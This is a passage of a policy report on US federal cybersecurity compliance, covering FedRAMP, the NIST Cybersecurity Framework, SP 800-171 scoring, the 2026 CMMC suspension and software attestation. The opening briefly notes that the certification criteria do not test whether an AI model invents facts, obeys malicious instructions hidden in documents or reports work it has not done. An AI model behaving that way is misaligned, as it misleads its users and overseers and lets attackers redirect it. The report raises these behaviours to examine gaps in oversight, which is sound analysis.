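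None of the five criteria tests how a model behaves. A product could meet all of them and still invent facts, follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, or report work it had not done. Only the rule on training data mentions a model, and it concerns where information goes. A draft of the 2024 framework stated that FedRAMP "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service. The draft allowed FedRAMP to ask for performance measurements or responsible-use policies, but the 2025 criteria require neither.

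FedRAMP could test a model's behaviour without a new law. Young's memorandum allows expert teams to attack a service at any point during or after its authorization, and these teams could try to trick a model into misusing its access. But the memorandum, like SP 800-53, describes the purpose of assessments as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### Many customers, one boundary

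FedRAMP spread through the cloud industry because one approval made a company eligible to sell to many agencies. DoD increased demand by requiring its contractors' cloud providers to meet the Moderate level or an equivalent. Companies also have more to lose from failing to meet security requirements than agencies do. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) sent every provider a test message, and 10 offerings whose providers did not reply could now lose their certification.

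An assessor examines only the parts of a service that fall within the assessment's boundary. Under 20x, the boundary includes only what can directly affect customers' information. This spares providers from documenting irrelevant systems, but a service often depends on other companies' products. Young told agencies to presume that a service's existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate when another provider builds on that service. If the invoice agent runs on a certified cloud platform, its assessor can therefore rely on an earlier assessment that covered the platform's security but not how the agent handles invoices.

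An agency that builds an agent on a certified platform only for its own use may not need a FedRAMP certification for the agent, because M-24-15 excludes most such systems. The agency must still authorize the agent under FISMA.

Even when the supplier's agent is certified, the agency decides what to connect it to. If the finance office lets the invoice agent approve payments, the supplier's certification does not cover that decision, and the agency has to catch the mistake in its own review. At the July 2026 meeting, advisory committee members discussed how agencies could concentrate on these questions of use, data and connections to other systems instead of repeating checks an assessor has already done.

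## The Cybersecurity Framework: widely used, seldom required by contract

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a good test of whether NIST guidance always becomes mandatory, as SP 800-53 and FedRAMP might suggest. The framework is a general guide to managing the risk of attacks on an organization's computers. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that people had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021. Federal agencies have had to use it since 2017, but the order requiring them to do so did not extend to their suppliers.

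### Voluntary by design

The framework began as a substitute for legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) recounts that Congress considered bills in 2011 and 2012 to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, but passed none. In February 2013 President Obama acted without Congress. The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST a year to produce a framework and required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to run a voluntary program promoting it.

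The order left open the possibility of binding requirements. It asked DoD and GSA for advice on writing security standards into government contracts, and it told the agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to report whether they had authority to base requirements on the framework. But it gave those regulators no new powers, so any that wanted to impose the framework had to rely on existing law.

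NIST published version 1.0 of the framework on 12 February 2014. That December, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, *Public Law 113–274* (2014), gave NIST the continuing job of supporting a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards. As with its standards for agencies, NIST may not require particular products or solutions, and no government agency may use information that companies gave NIST for this purpose to regulate a company. The act neither conferred nor removed regulatory authority, so regulators and contracting officers could still require the framework under their existing powers. Security Magazine suggested that industry groups and even courts might adopt the framework as a benchmark.

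The framework became binding on federal agencies on 11 May 2017, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 13800*. The order required every agency head to use the framework "or any successor document" and to report within 90 days on the agency's risks and its plan for adopting the framework. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said that agencies would now "practice what we preach", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Because the order covers successors, the duty carried over to version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. The order mentions procurement only to direct agencies to prefer shared IT services, and doesn't require them to demand the framework from suppliers.

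### Outcomes and profiles

NIST (2024) divides version 2.0 into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. They contain 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desired outcome without prescribing how to reach it. One of the shortest, PR.AA-03, reads in full: "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated." A firm that relies on passwords and a firm that issues physical security keys could both say they achieve it.

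An organization applies the outcomes by writing profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves, or is trying to achieve, and to what extent. A Target Profile records the outcomes it wants. The organization then plans the work needed to close the gap between the two. The invoice-agent firm from the earlier example might record that its engineers share one administrator account and set a target of separate accounts by June. A group of organizations can also publish a Community Profile for their sector or for a technology. Four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organization manages its risks, but NIST sets no minimum tier.

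The Framework's difference from SP 800-53 is easiest to see where both cover the same subject. The table compares a Framework outcome on access rights with AC-6, the SP 800-53 control on least privilege.

| | Framework outcome PR.AA-05 | SP 800-53 control AC-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The organization sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows least privilege and separation of duties | Users, and processes acting for them, have only the access that their assigned tasks need |
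| Scope | Whatever part of the organization the profile covers | A particular system |
| Who decides whether it applies | The organization, in its Target Profile | For federal systems, the moderate and high baselines include it by default |
| Method of checking | The organization chooses | SP 800-53A lists points to verify |
| Result | A description of progress | A finding on each point |

Suppose the firm has a sound access policy and reviews permissions every year, but one engineer still holds administrator rights from a demonstration. An assessor checking AC-6 would compare the account with the engineer's tasks and record a failure, but in a profile the firm could truthfully report that it partly achieves PR.AA-05 and plans to do better. NIST warns that the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform", and that an SP 800-53 control may be only one of many references an organization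 needs to achieve a single outcome.

Assessors could easily check some outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of hardware, but most could not check others, such as leadership that fosters an "ethical" culture. A contracting officer could make many of the outcomes testable by naming the system, the evidence and the deadline, but that would mean rewriting much of SP 800-53 for each contract. DoD kept its contractors on an older edition of SP 800-171 partly because the new one left some details to be filled in, and the framework would leave nearly every detail to be filled in if it were used as a contract requirement.

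### Who pushes organizations to use it

The executive order is the clearest case of compulsion. By May 2018, OMB and DHS had assessed 96 agencies and rated 71 of them at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. As with SP 800-53, however, agencies could not lose a contract for doing badly.

Sector regulators have more power over private firms. In finance, an industry council wrote a profile that links the framework to existing regulations, and asked regulators to recognize or adopt it. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms focus on what their regulators require, so recognition could lead more of them to use the framework. The profile was still optional when GAO reported in 2022.

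The Transportation Security Administration took a more direct approach after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. It ordered operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and develop contingency plans. An inspector can check whether an operator has done each of these things without interpreting a Cybersecurity Framework profile.

Ohio offers companies a legal benefit instead. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, enacted in 2018, gives a company an affirmative defence against tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach. The company can defeat such a claim by proving that it had a written security program and followed it. The program must "reasonably conform" to a recognized standard and suit the company's size and resources. The accepted standards include the Cybersecurity Framework,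 SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and FedRAMP's assessment framework. When NIST revises the Cybersecurity Framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

Ohio's law doesn't require companies to use any of these standards, and it doesn't let anyone sue a company for ignoring them. The defence may be hard to use. The law firm Vorys points out in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a company may struggle to prove that it conforms. Because the defence covers only tort claims, it would not help a supplier that broke a security term in a government contract.

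Private customers can write the framework into their own contracts. NIST suggests giving suppliers a Target Profile to meet, and outcome GV.SC-05 calls for organizations to include security requirements in their agreements with suppliers. Insurers could also ask for a profile before pricing a policy. NIST's advice doesn't show how often customers or insurers do these things, and a claim that insurers routinely require a profile would need support from application forms or policy wording.

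Many organizations may use the framework simply because they find it useful. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) draws on interviews with 12 organizations in six sectors. All 12 were using the framework fully or partly, and they reported benefits such as identifying risks and adopting common standards. But GAO selected the 12, so their answers are weak evidence of how common such use is.

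### Counting the users

The 2014 act required GAO to study how widely critical infrastructure sectors had adopted the framework. In 2018, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that none of the federal agencies responsible for the 16 sectors had measured adoption. By November 2021, agencies had measured adoption among at least some organizations in three sectors, taken first steps toward measuring it in four more, and done nothing to measure it in the other nine. The figures below come from GAO's reports and later updates.

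| Group | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, 2020 | About 95% of contracts, leaving out off-the-shelf purchases, contained the SP 800-171 clause | Measures the presence of a clause about another document |
| Water utilities, 2021 | 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework | Utilities volunteered for the assessments |
| Energy companies, by 2021 | 71% of poll respondents used it, most of them alongside the Energy Department's own model | The department polled 145 experts at 77 companies |
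| Small and midsize technology firms, 2019 | 63 of 100 used it | Too few responses to describe any sector |
| Hospitals, 2023 | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of it | Covers only hospitals that answered |
| Food and agriculture, 2025 | Unknown | Companies were unwilling to share information |

"Adoption" has no fixed meaning in these figures. The Environmental Protection Agency reported progress at 146 water utilities, apparently the same ones it counted as adopters. They had put 38 per cent of the framework's activities in place at their first assessment and 50 per cent after two follow-ups, so a utility could evidently count as an adopter with half the activities not yet in place.

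The contractor figure is the highest in the table and the least informative about use of the framework. DoD had matched SP 800-171's requirements to the framework's functions, so it treated a clause requiring SP 800-171 as a sign that the contractor was using the framework. But a contractor could comply with that clause without reading the framework, or sign the contract without complying with the clause or reading the framework.

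The third sector with a measurement was government facilities, where officials relied on reports that agencies had to file under the 2017 order. Two of the three measurements therefore depended on records that existed because of a binding requirement. Elsewhere, agencies had to ask companies to volunteer information. Treasury says it cannot compel financial firms to answer, and GAO's recommendation that Treasury report on improvements across the sector was still open in 2026.

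Other rules can discourage adoption. In 2018, officials told GAO that regulatory and industry requirements inhibited some organizations from adopting the framework. A company with a limited security budget has reason to spend it first on complying with rules that carry a penalty.

### Is it a procurement requirement in practice?

The framework could be required in practice without appearing in any regulation. If most agencies refused to buy from firms that didn't use it, those firms would have to adopt it even though the 2014 act calls it voluntary. Some evidence suggests this may be happening. Agencies must use the framework themselves, NIST encourages organizations to set security terms for their suppliers, and some contracting officers may well ask bidders how they apply it.

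A common procurement requirement would leave records in solicitations, clauses and assessments. DoD could count how many of its contracts contained the SP 800-171 clause, but it had to infer from that clause how many contractors used the Cybersecurity Framework. If contracts routinely required the framework, DoD would have had little need to infer its use from another clause.

Vendors and consultants, who sell compliance products and services, often describe the framework in stronger terms than NIST does. The Art of Service, which offers a compliance platform, advertises the framework's "106 controls" and explains what it "requires, control by control". NIST calls the same 106 items outcomes and says that it does not prescribe how to achieve them. A supplier relying on the advertisement might mistake them for legal duties.

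The framework became mandatory for federal agencies a little over three years after its release, but after more than twelve years it is still mostly optional for the companies that sell to them. The evidence doesn't support calling it a de facto requirement for federal suppliers in general.

### A vocabulary for later guidance

The framework has had more influence as a common language. Its identifiers let an agency refer to an outcome such as PR.AA-05 without defining it again, and published mappings connect the outcomes to controls in SP 800-53 and other documents. In October 2022, CISA issued basic security goals for critical infrastructure, each aligned with a practice in the framework. The Energy Department also mapped its own assessment model to the framework. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to the risks of AI, uses the same structure of functions, categories and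 subcategories.

NIST is still extending the framework. In August 2026 it released a draft guide to using generative AI for framework analysis, with ready-made prompts and files from a fictitious company (Vance 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). NIST has also drafted a profile of the framework for AI, and security practices published in October 2026 cite its identifiers.

This lets the framework enter contracts indirectly. An agency can write new advice around PR.AA-05, a supplier can follow the mapping to AC-6, and a contracting officer can require AC-6, which assessors already know how to test. This works best for properties the framework already names. The framework has outcomes for limiting access and keeping logs, but none for honest reporting.

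The Framework's identifiers also change between versions. In version 2.0, NIST moved some outcomes and left their old identifiers unused. Guidance that still uses those identifiers cites outcomes that readers won't find under them in the current version.

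## SP 800-171 and CMMC: a contract clause, a certification scheme and its suspension

GAO's highest figure for defence contractors' use of the Cybersecurity Framework came from counting a clause about a different NIST document, SP 800-171. Within a year, SP 800-171 went from being advice to being a contract term. DoD has spent the decade since trying to find out whether its contractors follow it. In 2026 it suspended most of the scheme it had built to check compliance.

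### A clause with a deadline

NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015 for organizations that keep CUI on their own computers. The document is meant to protect the confidentiality of that information, not to keep a production line running during an attack. NIST started with the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and removed controls that applied only to federal agencies or did little for confidentiality. Revision 2, which DoD still enforces, contains 110 requirements, including least privilege, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and logs that trace actions to individual users.

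In the same year, DoD rewrote its DFARS clause on covered defence information, number 252.204-7012, to require SP 800-171. Contractors had until 31 December 2017 to implement it. Besides the flow-down duty, the clause gives them two others:

- They must report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case DoD wants to examine them.
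- Any outside cloud service they use for covered information must be equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. At the end of 2023 DoD defined "equivalent" strictly: an outside assessor has to find that the service meets the whole baseline.

DoD let firms meet the deadline with a written security plan and a schedule for finishing the remaining work, and for several years it asked few of them for proof of compliance. In 2019 its inspector general reported that the contractors it had audited did not consistently implement requirements such as multifactor authentication. Firms that had paid for the safeguards were competing for contracts with firms that had saved money by omitting them.

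### Turning 110 requirements into a score

From late 2020, DoD required contractors to score themselves and file the result in a database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A firm starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much the gap endangers the information. A firm that has met none scores −203.

Suppose the invoice-agent firm from the earlier example takes on defence work, stores CUI on its own computers and has met all but three requirements.

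| Unmet requirement | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | 5 |
| Least privilege | 3 |
| Privacy and security notices for users | 1 |

Its score is 110 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 101.

Despite that near-perfect score, a thief with one employee's password might be able to log in and read far more than that employee needs. DoD's certification rules therefore also limit which gaps a firm can leave open. A firm with at least 88 points can receive a conditional certification and finish the rest under a remediation plan, but the plan may contain only one-point gaps, with a narrow exception for encryption. This firm would have to fix its authentication and access rights first and could leave only the notices for later. *CMMC in 2026*, a guide by the consultancy USFCR, says the firm would then have 180 days to close the plan and that firms at the lowest certification level can't use such plans.

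### Five years to write the rules

DoD established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to verify these scores rather than rely on trust. The first version, released in 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessment of every firm that handled CUI. In 2021 DoD announced a simpler version with three levels, which dropped the requirements that DoD had added to NIST's 110 and let some firms assess themselves.

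CMMC stayed largely on hold through 2022, 2023 and much of 2024 while DoD wrote the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. DoD finalized the rule that created the program in October 2024, and the rule took effect that December. Contracting officers still needed a separate acquisition rule before they could put CMMC into contracts. DoD issued that rule on 10 September 2025 (Howard, 2025, *DOD Issues Final DFARS Rule for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program*), and it took effect on 10 November.

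DoD's 2020 interim rule would have made CMMC a general contract requirement on 1 October 2025, before the revised scheme was ready. According to Friedman (2025), in *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*, DoD prevented this by issuing a class deviation in which it told contracting officers not to use the CMMC clause.

The planned dates in this table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

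| Level | Information the firm holds | Requirements | Who assesses it | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is non-public but less sensitive than CUI | 15 basic safeguards from the FAR | The firm, every year | 10 November 2025 |
| 2 (self) | Some CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The firm, every three years | 10 November 2025 |
| 2 (outside) | Most CUI | The same 110 | An accredited assessor, every three years | 10 November 2026 |
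| 3 | The most sensitive CUI | The 110, plus 24 from a companion NIST document | DoD's own assessors | 10 November 2027 |

By November 2028, every DoD contract would have required one of the three levels. A senior official at each contractor must affirm continued compliance every year. Prime contractors must also require a level from their subcontractors, based on the information each subcontractor receives.

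CMMC added almost nothing to what firms at Level 2 already had to do under the 2015 clause. The long delay came from trying to agree on who should check compliance.

### Why contractors still follow Revision 2

In May 2024 DoD issued a class deviation that held contractors to Revision 2 of SP 800-171. Days later, NIST published Revision 3 and marked Revision 2 as withdrawn. DoD's main objection to Revision 3 was that it left some values blank. DoD published its own values in April 2025 but kept the deviation in place. By then it had also written Revision 2 into the CMMC program rule, so it would have to amend a regulation to move the program to Revision 3. In July 2026 DoD announced that it would continue to enforce Revision 2.

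This is an unusually well-documented example of lock-in. DoD's scoring method assumes the 110 requirements of Revision 2, and Revision 3 has 97, so DoD would have to assign new weights to all of them. Assessors trained on Revision 2, and contractors based their security plans on it. Each is a sensible reason to wait, and together they can delay a change for years after the original objection no longer applies.

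The harm from lock-in is harder to establish. Revision 3 includes a group of requirements on supply-chain risk that Revision 2 lacks, so contractors on Revision 2 are missing at least those. But there is no good evidence that these contractors suffer more breaches, and a firm that started work in 2020 has not had to start again. Lock-in may also encourage compliance, because contractors who expected a new edition every few years might put off complying with the current one.

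### Too few assessors

Certification under the planned Phase II depended on private assessors. In May 2026 there were 103 authorized assessment organizations (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). DoD had expected about 80,000 firms to need an assessment from one of them (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). That is an average of about 777 firms per organization, so on a three-year cycle each organization would have to complete roughly one assessment every working day.

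DoD did not plan to assess everyone in the first year, so the shortage would have grown more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. But Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the IT firm OSIbeyond, told Host that only about 1 per cent of the 100,000 firms he thought needed Level 2 certification had it. A contracting officer who insisted on certificates in November might have had hardly any bidders.

Costs are less certain. When it announced the suspension, DoD cited Small Business Administration estimates, reported by MeriTalk, of $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that is allowed to assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessment, because the firm must still install and document the safeguards. They may not be entirely comparable, since firms that can assess themselves could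 hold less sensitive information and need less work.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, eight months after CMMC entered contracts, DoD suspended Phase II and every later milestone. According to the law firm Pillsbury, program managers could ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. The suspension also stopped the rollout of Level 3.

The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) justifies the suspension on the grounds that CMMC had "created prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and that data from the SBA and others showed it was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The announcement doesn't give the number of companies that left, which can't be inferred from an estimate of certification costs. Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) quotes a stronger objection, that the program was "structurally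 incompatible" with DoD's need to expand its supplier base quickly.

Dave Schroeder, who directs national security initiatives at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested a simpler explanation, that too few contractors would have been ready by November. The assessor numbers make this plausible. It is also compatible with DoD's account, because DoD loses bidders whether firms can't get certified in time or can't afford to.

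DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had a different complaint, about the program itself. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that she told a conference in September, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She objected that an assessment captures a single moment and that CMMC never mentioned how to protect a manufacturing line. The point about manufacturing is correct, but it applies equally to SP 800-171, which NIST wrote to keep information confidential and DoD then made the main security requirement for companies that build weapons. Removing the outside assessor does not add any protection for manufacturing lines.

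The suspension left most of the underlying duties in place. Contractors must still implement the 110 requirements, score themselves, report incidents and protect covered information. The law firm Wiley explains in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* that most of these duties come from outside the CMMC program, so pausing it could not remove them. DoD stopped the outside checks in a day, but the superseded edition of NIST's guidance stayed in force.

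### A review without a decision

A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. DoD asked the public for advice by 14 August and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. The respondents were not a neutral sample, because firms with high costs had the most reason to reply. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, DoD intended to use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller companies.

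Respondents also complained that DoD's own offices marked CUI inconsistently, Harper reports. A supplier that can't tell which files count as CUI has to guess or protect everything at the higher standard. Better marking might save small firms money without weakening any safeguard.

In a class deviation dated 3 September, before the review ended, DoD told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) treats this as harder to reverse than the July announcement. That may be true in practice, since officers now have to change the contracts themselves. But a deviation is not a regulation. It changes what contracting officers do without repealing the CMMC rules, and DoD could withdraw it with another memorandum.

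This was DoD's third class deviation on the subject in under three years, and each one delayed or removed a requirement. The 2024 deviation kept contractors on the old edition of SP 800-171, the 2025 one postponed CMMC, and the 2026 one removed the outside assessments.

The task force's deadline was 11 September. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems. By early December, DoD had apparently not decided whether outside assessments would return. The decision also matters to AI suppliers, because Congress has ordered an AI security framework linked to CMMC.

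### What a self-reported score is worth

During the pause, DoD relies on firms' own scores and on "select government-led assessments". It hasn't said how many assessments it will carry out.

Contractors are reporting higher scores but are less confident that those scores are accurate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors that Merrill Research conducted in May 2026, before the suspension. The average score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier. Before that, the average had been negative in every year of the survey. In 2026, 65 per cent of the firms were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 per cent in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2024. Only 1 per cent considered themselves completely prepared for certification.

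CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissioned the survey. Kiteworks, which sells software for protecting sensitive files, published its own survey in the same week. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found the two surveys consistent, but both companies stand to gain if contractors feel unprepared.

Still, a vendor would gain little from inventing a rise in scores. The approach of Phase II may have made firms examine their own systems more closely, and some may have found that their earlier confidence was misplaced. If so, the prospect of an outside check improved self-assessment before any mandatory check took place. The survey can't confirm this because it didn't follow the same firms from year to year or compare them with firms that expected no assessment.

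Even taken at face value, an average of +51 is poor. More than eight years after the deadline in the clause, the surveyed firms were on average 59 points short of full implementation.

Some scores have been plainly false. The Justice Department has reached several settlements under the False Claims Act, including these three:

| Contractor | Settlement | The statement at issue |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104. A consultant later told the company that the true figure was −142, and it took almost a year to correct the record |
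| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that, the government alleged, did not exist |
| Logzone, 2026 | About $500,000 | It reported a nearly perfect score, which a DoD audit found to be wildly inaccurate |

MORSECORP's own consultant had told it that its score was off by 246 points, but it corrected the score only after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the cloud rule. Whistleblowers brought the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech cases, and DoD's auditors exposed Logzone. The self-scoring system would not have caught any of them, because the database accepts whatever number the firm enters.

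The three settlements show that a firm can report a score near the top of the scale while missing most of the points, and that DoD may not find out for years. Three cases are too few to show how common false scores are.

### Small firms and outside checks

Small firms have a fair complaint about CMMC, because much of the cost of certification is fixed. A company with thirty employees may pay nearly as much as one with three hundred and has fewer contracts to spread the cost across. Davies said the program was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". A machine shop that makes one part for an aircraft could reasonably give up defence work rather than pay for certification.

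The CyberSheath survey seems to be evidence against this. Just over half of the respondents called their compliance budgets "just right", another 24 per cent said they had more than enough, and 90 per cent supported a legal minimum standard. But the survey reached only current defence contractors, so it excluded firms that had left over the cost or had never bid because of it.

Some defenders of outside assessment built it or earn their living from it, though that doesn't make them wrong. Katie Arrington, who led the early work on CMMC and later served as DoD's chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, calls its market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy", but accepts that the program has unnecessary costs and inconsistent interpretations. Davies said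 the assessors' main question to DoD was how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and she acknowledged that DoD still had to resolve it.

The evidence supports outside checks more strongly than it supports CMMC's version. False scores are a real problem that self-assessment can't solve. But CMMC would have sent an assessor to tens of thousands of firms every three years, and the firms would have paid their assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in FedRAMP. DoD could instead audit a random sample of firms each year at its own expense. Firms could not predict when a false score would be caught, and honest small firms would usually pay nothing extra. This would work only if DoD audited enough firms to deter false scores, which it never did before CMMC.

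Nobody has shown that certified contractors lose less information to attackers, either. DoD suspended Phase II before it could produce that comparison.

Some contractors will get certified anyway because their customers insist on it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 78.2 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor. The sponsor, Redspin, sells CMMC preparation and assessment support, so its respondents may be unusually committed. Among the prime contractors, only 23.3 per cent were relaxing the Phase II requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent hadn't decided. Subcontractors may therefore still need a certificate to work for some prime contractors, even though DoD contracting officers are no longer allowed to require one.

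## Software security attestation: a government-wide requirement later withdrawn

From September 2024 to January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement about secure development from the makers of most of the software they used. Like DoD's certification scheme, the statement drew on NIST guidance, but an OMB memorandum required agencies to collect it, and that requirement was never added to the FAR. OMB ended the requirement with another memorandum, less than two pages long.

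### From SolarWinds to a form

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network-management software, and many customers, including federal agencies, installed them. Because the updates came from a trusted supplier, an agency could follow its own security rules and still let the attackers in. CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* traces the attestation requirement to Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued on 12 May 2021 in response to the breach.

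The order, published in the Federal Register (2021), told NIST to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain and gave OMB 30 days from the guidance's release to start requiring agencies to follow it. It also set out a slower route through procurement rules. The Department of Homeland Security would recommend contract language, the FAR Council would amend the FAR, and agencies would then remove products that did not meet the amended rules from their large shared contracts.

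NIST released the main guidance, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF, SP 800-218), on 4 February 2022 (NIST, 2022). It covers preparing an organization, protecting its code from tampering, producing secure software and responding to flaws. NIST writes on its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, that it did not intend "to create a checklist to follow".

OMB needed something close to a checklist, so memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), allowed agencies to use only software whose producers attested to specified practices from the NIST guidance. It also ordered agencies to comply with that guidance "and any subsequent updates". The first deadline, for critical software, was in June 2023, but CISA had not finished the attestation form. Two days before the deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security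 of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023) postponed it. CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, which moved the deadlines to June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest, more than three years after the executive order.

### What the supplier signed

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signature meant that, to the best of that person's knowledge, the company consistently did four things:

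1. It built the software in secure environments, with separated systems, multifactor authentication, monitoring and encryption of sensitive data.
2. It made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
3. It kept records of where its own code and other companies' components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a policy for dealing with them, and ran a program for outsiders to report flaws.

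The company could also promise to tell agencies if it stopped doing any of this, and the attestation covered later versions of the product until it did. A wilfully false statement could be a crime. A supplier could attach an assessment by an accredited outside body instead of signing.

Qualifiers such as "good-faith effort" made the form easier to sign honestly but made it harder to prove that an attestation was false. A company that kept careless records could argue that better ones were not feasible.

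The form did not cover open-source software that agencies obtained directly, or free products such as web browsers, whose makers have no reason to negotiate with an agency. It also exempted components from other companies. Young argued that the producer of the finished product is best placed to ensure its security, which is reasonable for a code library that the producer can inspect. The thirty-person firm with the invoice-reading agent, however, could attest to its own code but would know little about how another company had trained the model inside its product. That other company would probably not have had to sign anything.

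### What the form kept and what it dropped

The form's appendix links the four items to 31 tasks in the framework, though only for reference. One task is to store code so that only people and tools that need access have it, a principle called least privilege, which the form itself does not mention. The table compares the form with some of the practices in the executive order and the framework.

| Practice | Source | On the form? |
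|---|---|---|
| Separate, protected build environments | Order and framework | Yes |
| Multifactor authentication for developers | Order | Yes |
| Vulnerability checks before release | Order and framework | Yes |
| A program for reporting flaws | Order | Yes |
| Records that prove the supplier follows the practices | Order | No, but an agency could ask |
| A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components | Order | No, but an agency could ask |
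| Security training and management commitment | Framework | No |
| Designing the software around likely attacks | Framework | No |
| Finding the root causes of flaws | Framework | No |

CISA and OMB may have left some practices out of the form because they are hard to check, but that can't explain the omission of the SBOM, which is easy to hand over and check for missing fields. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that the main concern of SAFECode, the software-security group he directs, was that the form covered only a subset of the framework.

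### If a supplier could not sign

A supplier that couldn't attest to a practice had to identify the practice, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and submit a plan for closing the gap. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the software but had to send OMB the plan and request an extension. If the agency wasn't satisfied, or didn't request the extension, it had to stop using the software.

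Giving up a payroll system because its maker wouldn't sign a form would hurt an agency at least as much as the maker, so the agency might well accept a weak plan for software it couldn't replace.

The requirement bound suppliers less directly than agencies. Howard's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* pointed out in April 2024 that the government still needed a FAR rule to turn agencies' internal duty into a procurement rule. Without that rule, a supplier that refused to sign the attestation form could lose an agency's business but broke no contract term, unless the agency had written one itself. The rule was never issued, and Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* reports that the government had already dropped the plan by the time OMB withdrew the requirement.

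### A plan to check the signatures

CISA wrote the form and ran an online repository for it, but had no official role in collecting attestations or checking that they were complete, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Cyber Order Changes Biden EO 14144* (2025). President Biden tried to change this with Executive Order 14144 on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), stated that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". Some of them may have signed truthfully, since the form asked suppliers to have a policy on flaws before release, not to guarantee a product without any.

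Under the plan, a new FAR clause would have required suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their federal customers. CISA would have checked every form for completeness and tested a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results by company and product and could have referred failures to the Attorney General. OMB would also have added practices from the next edition of the framework to its requirements.

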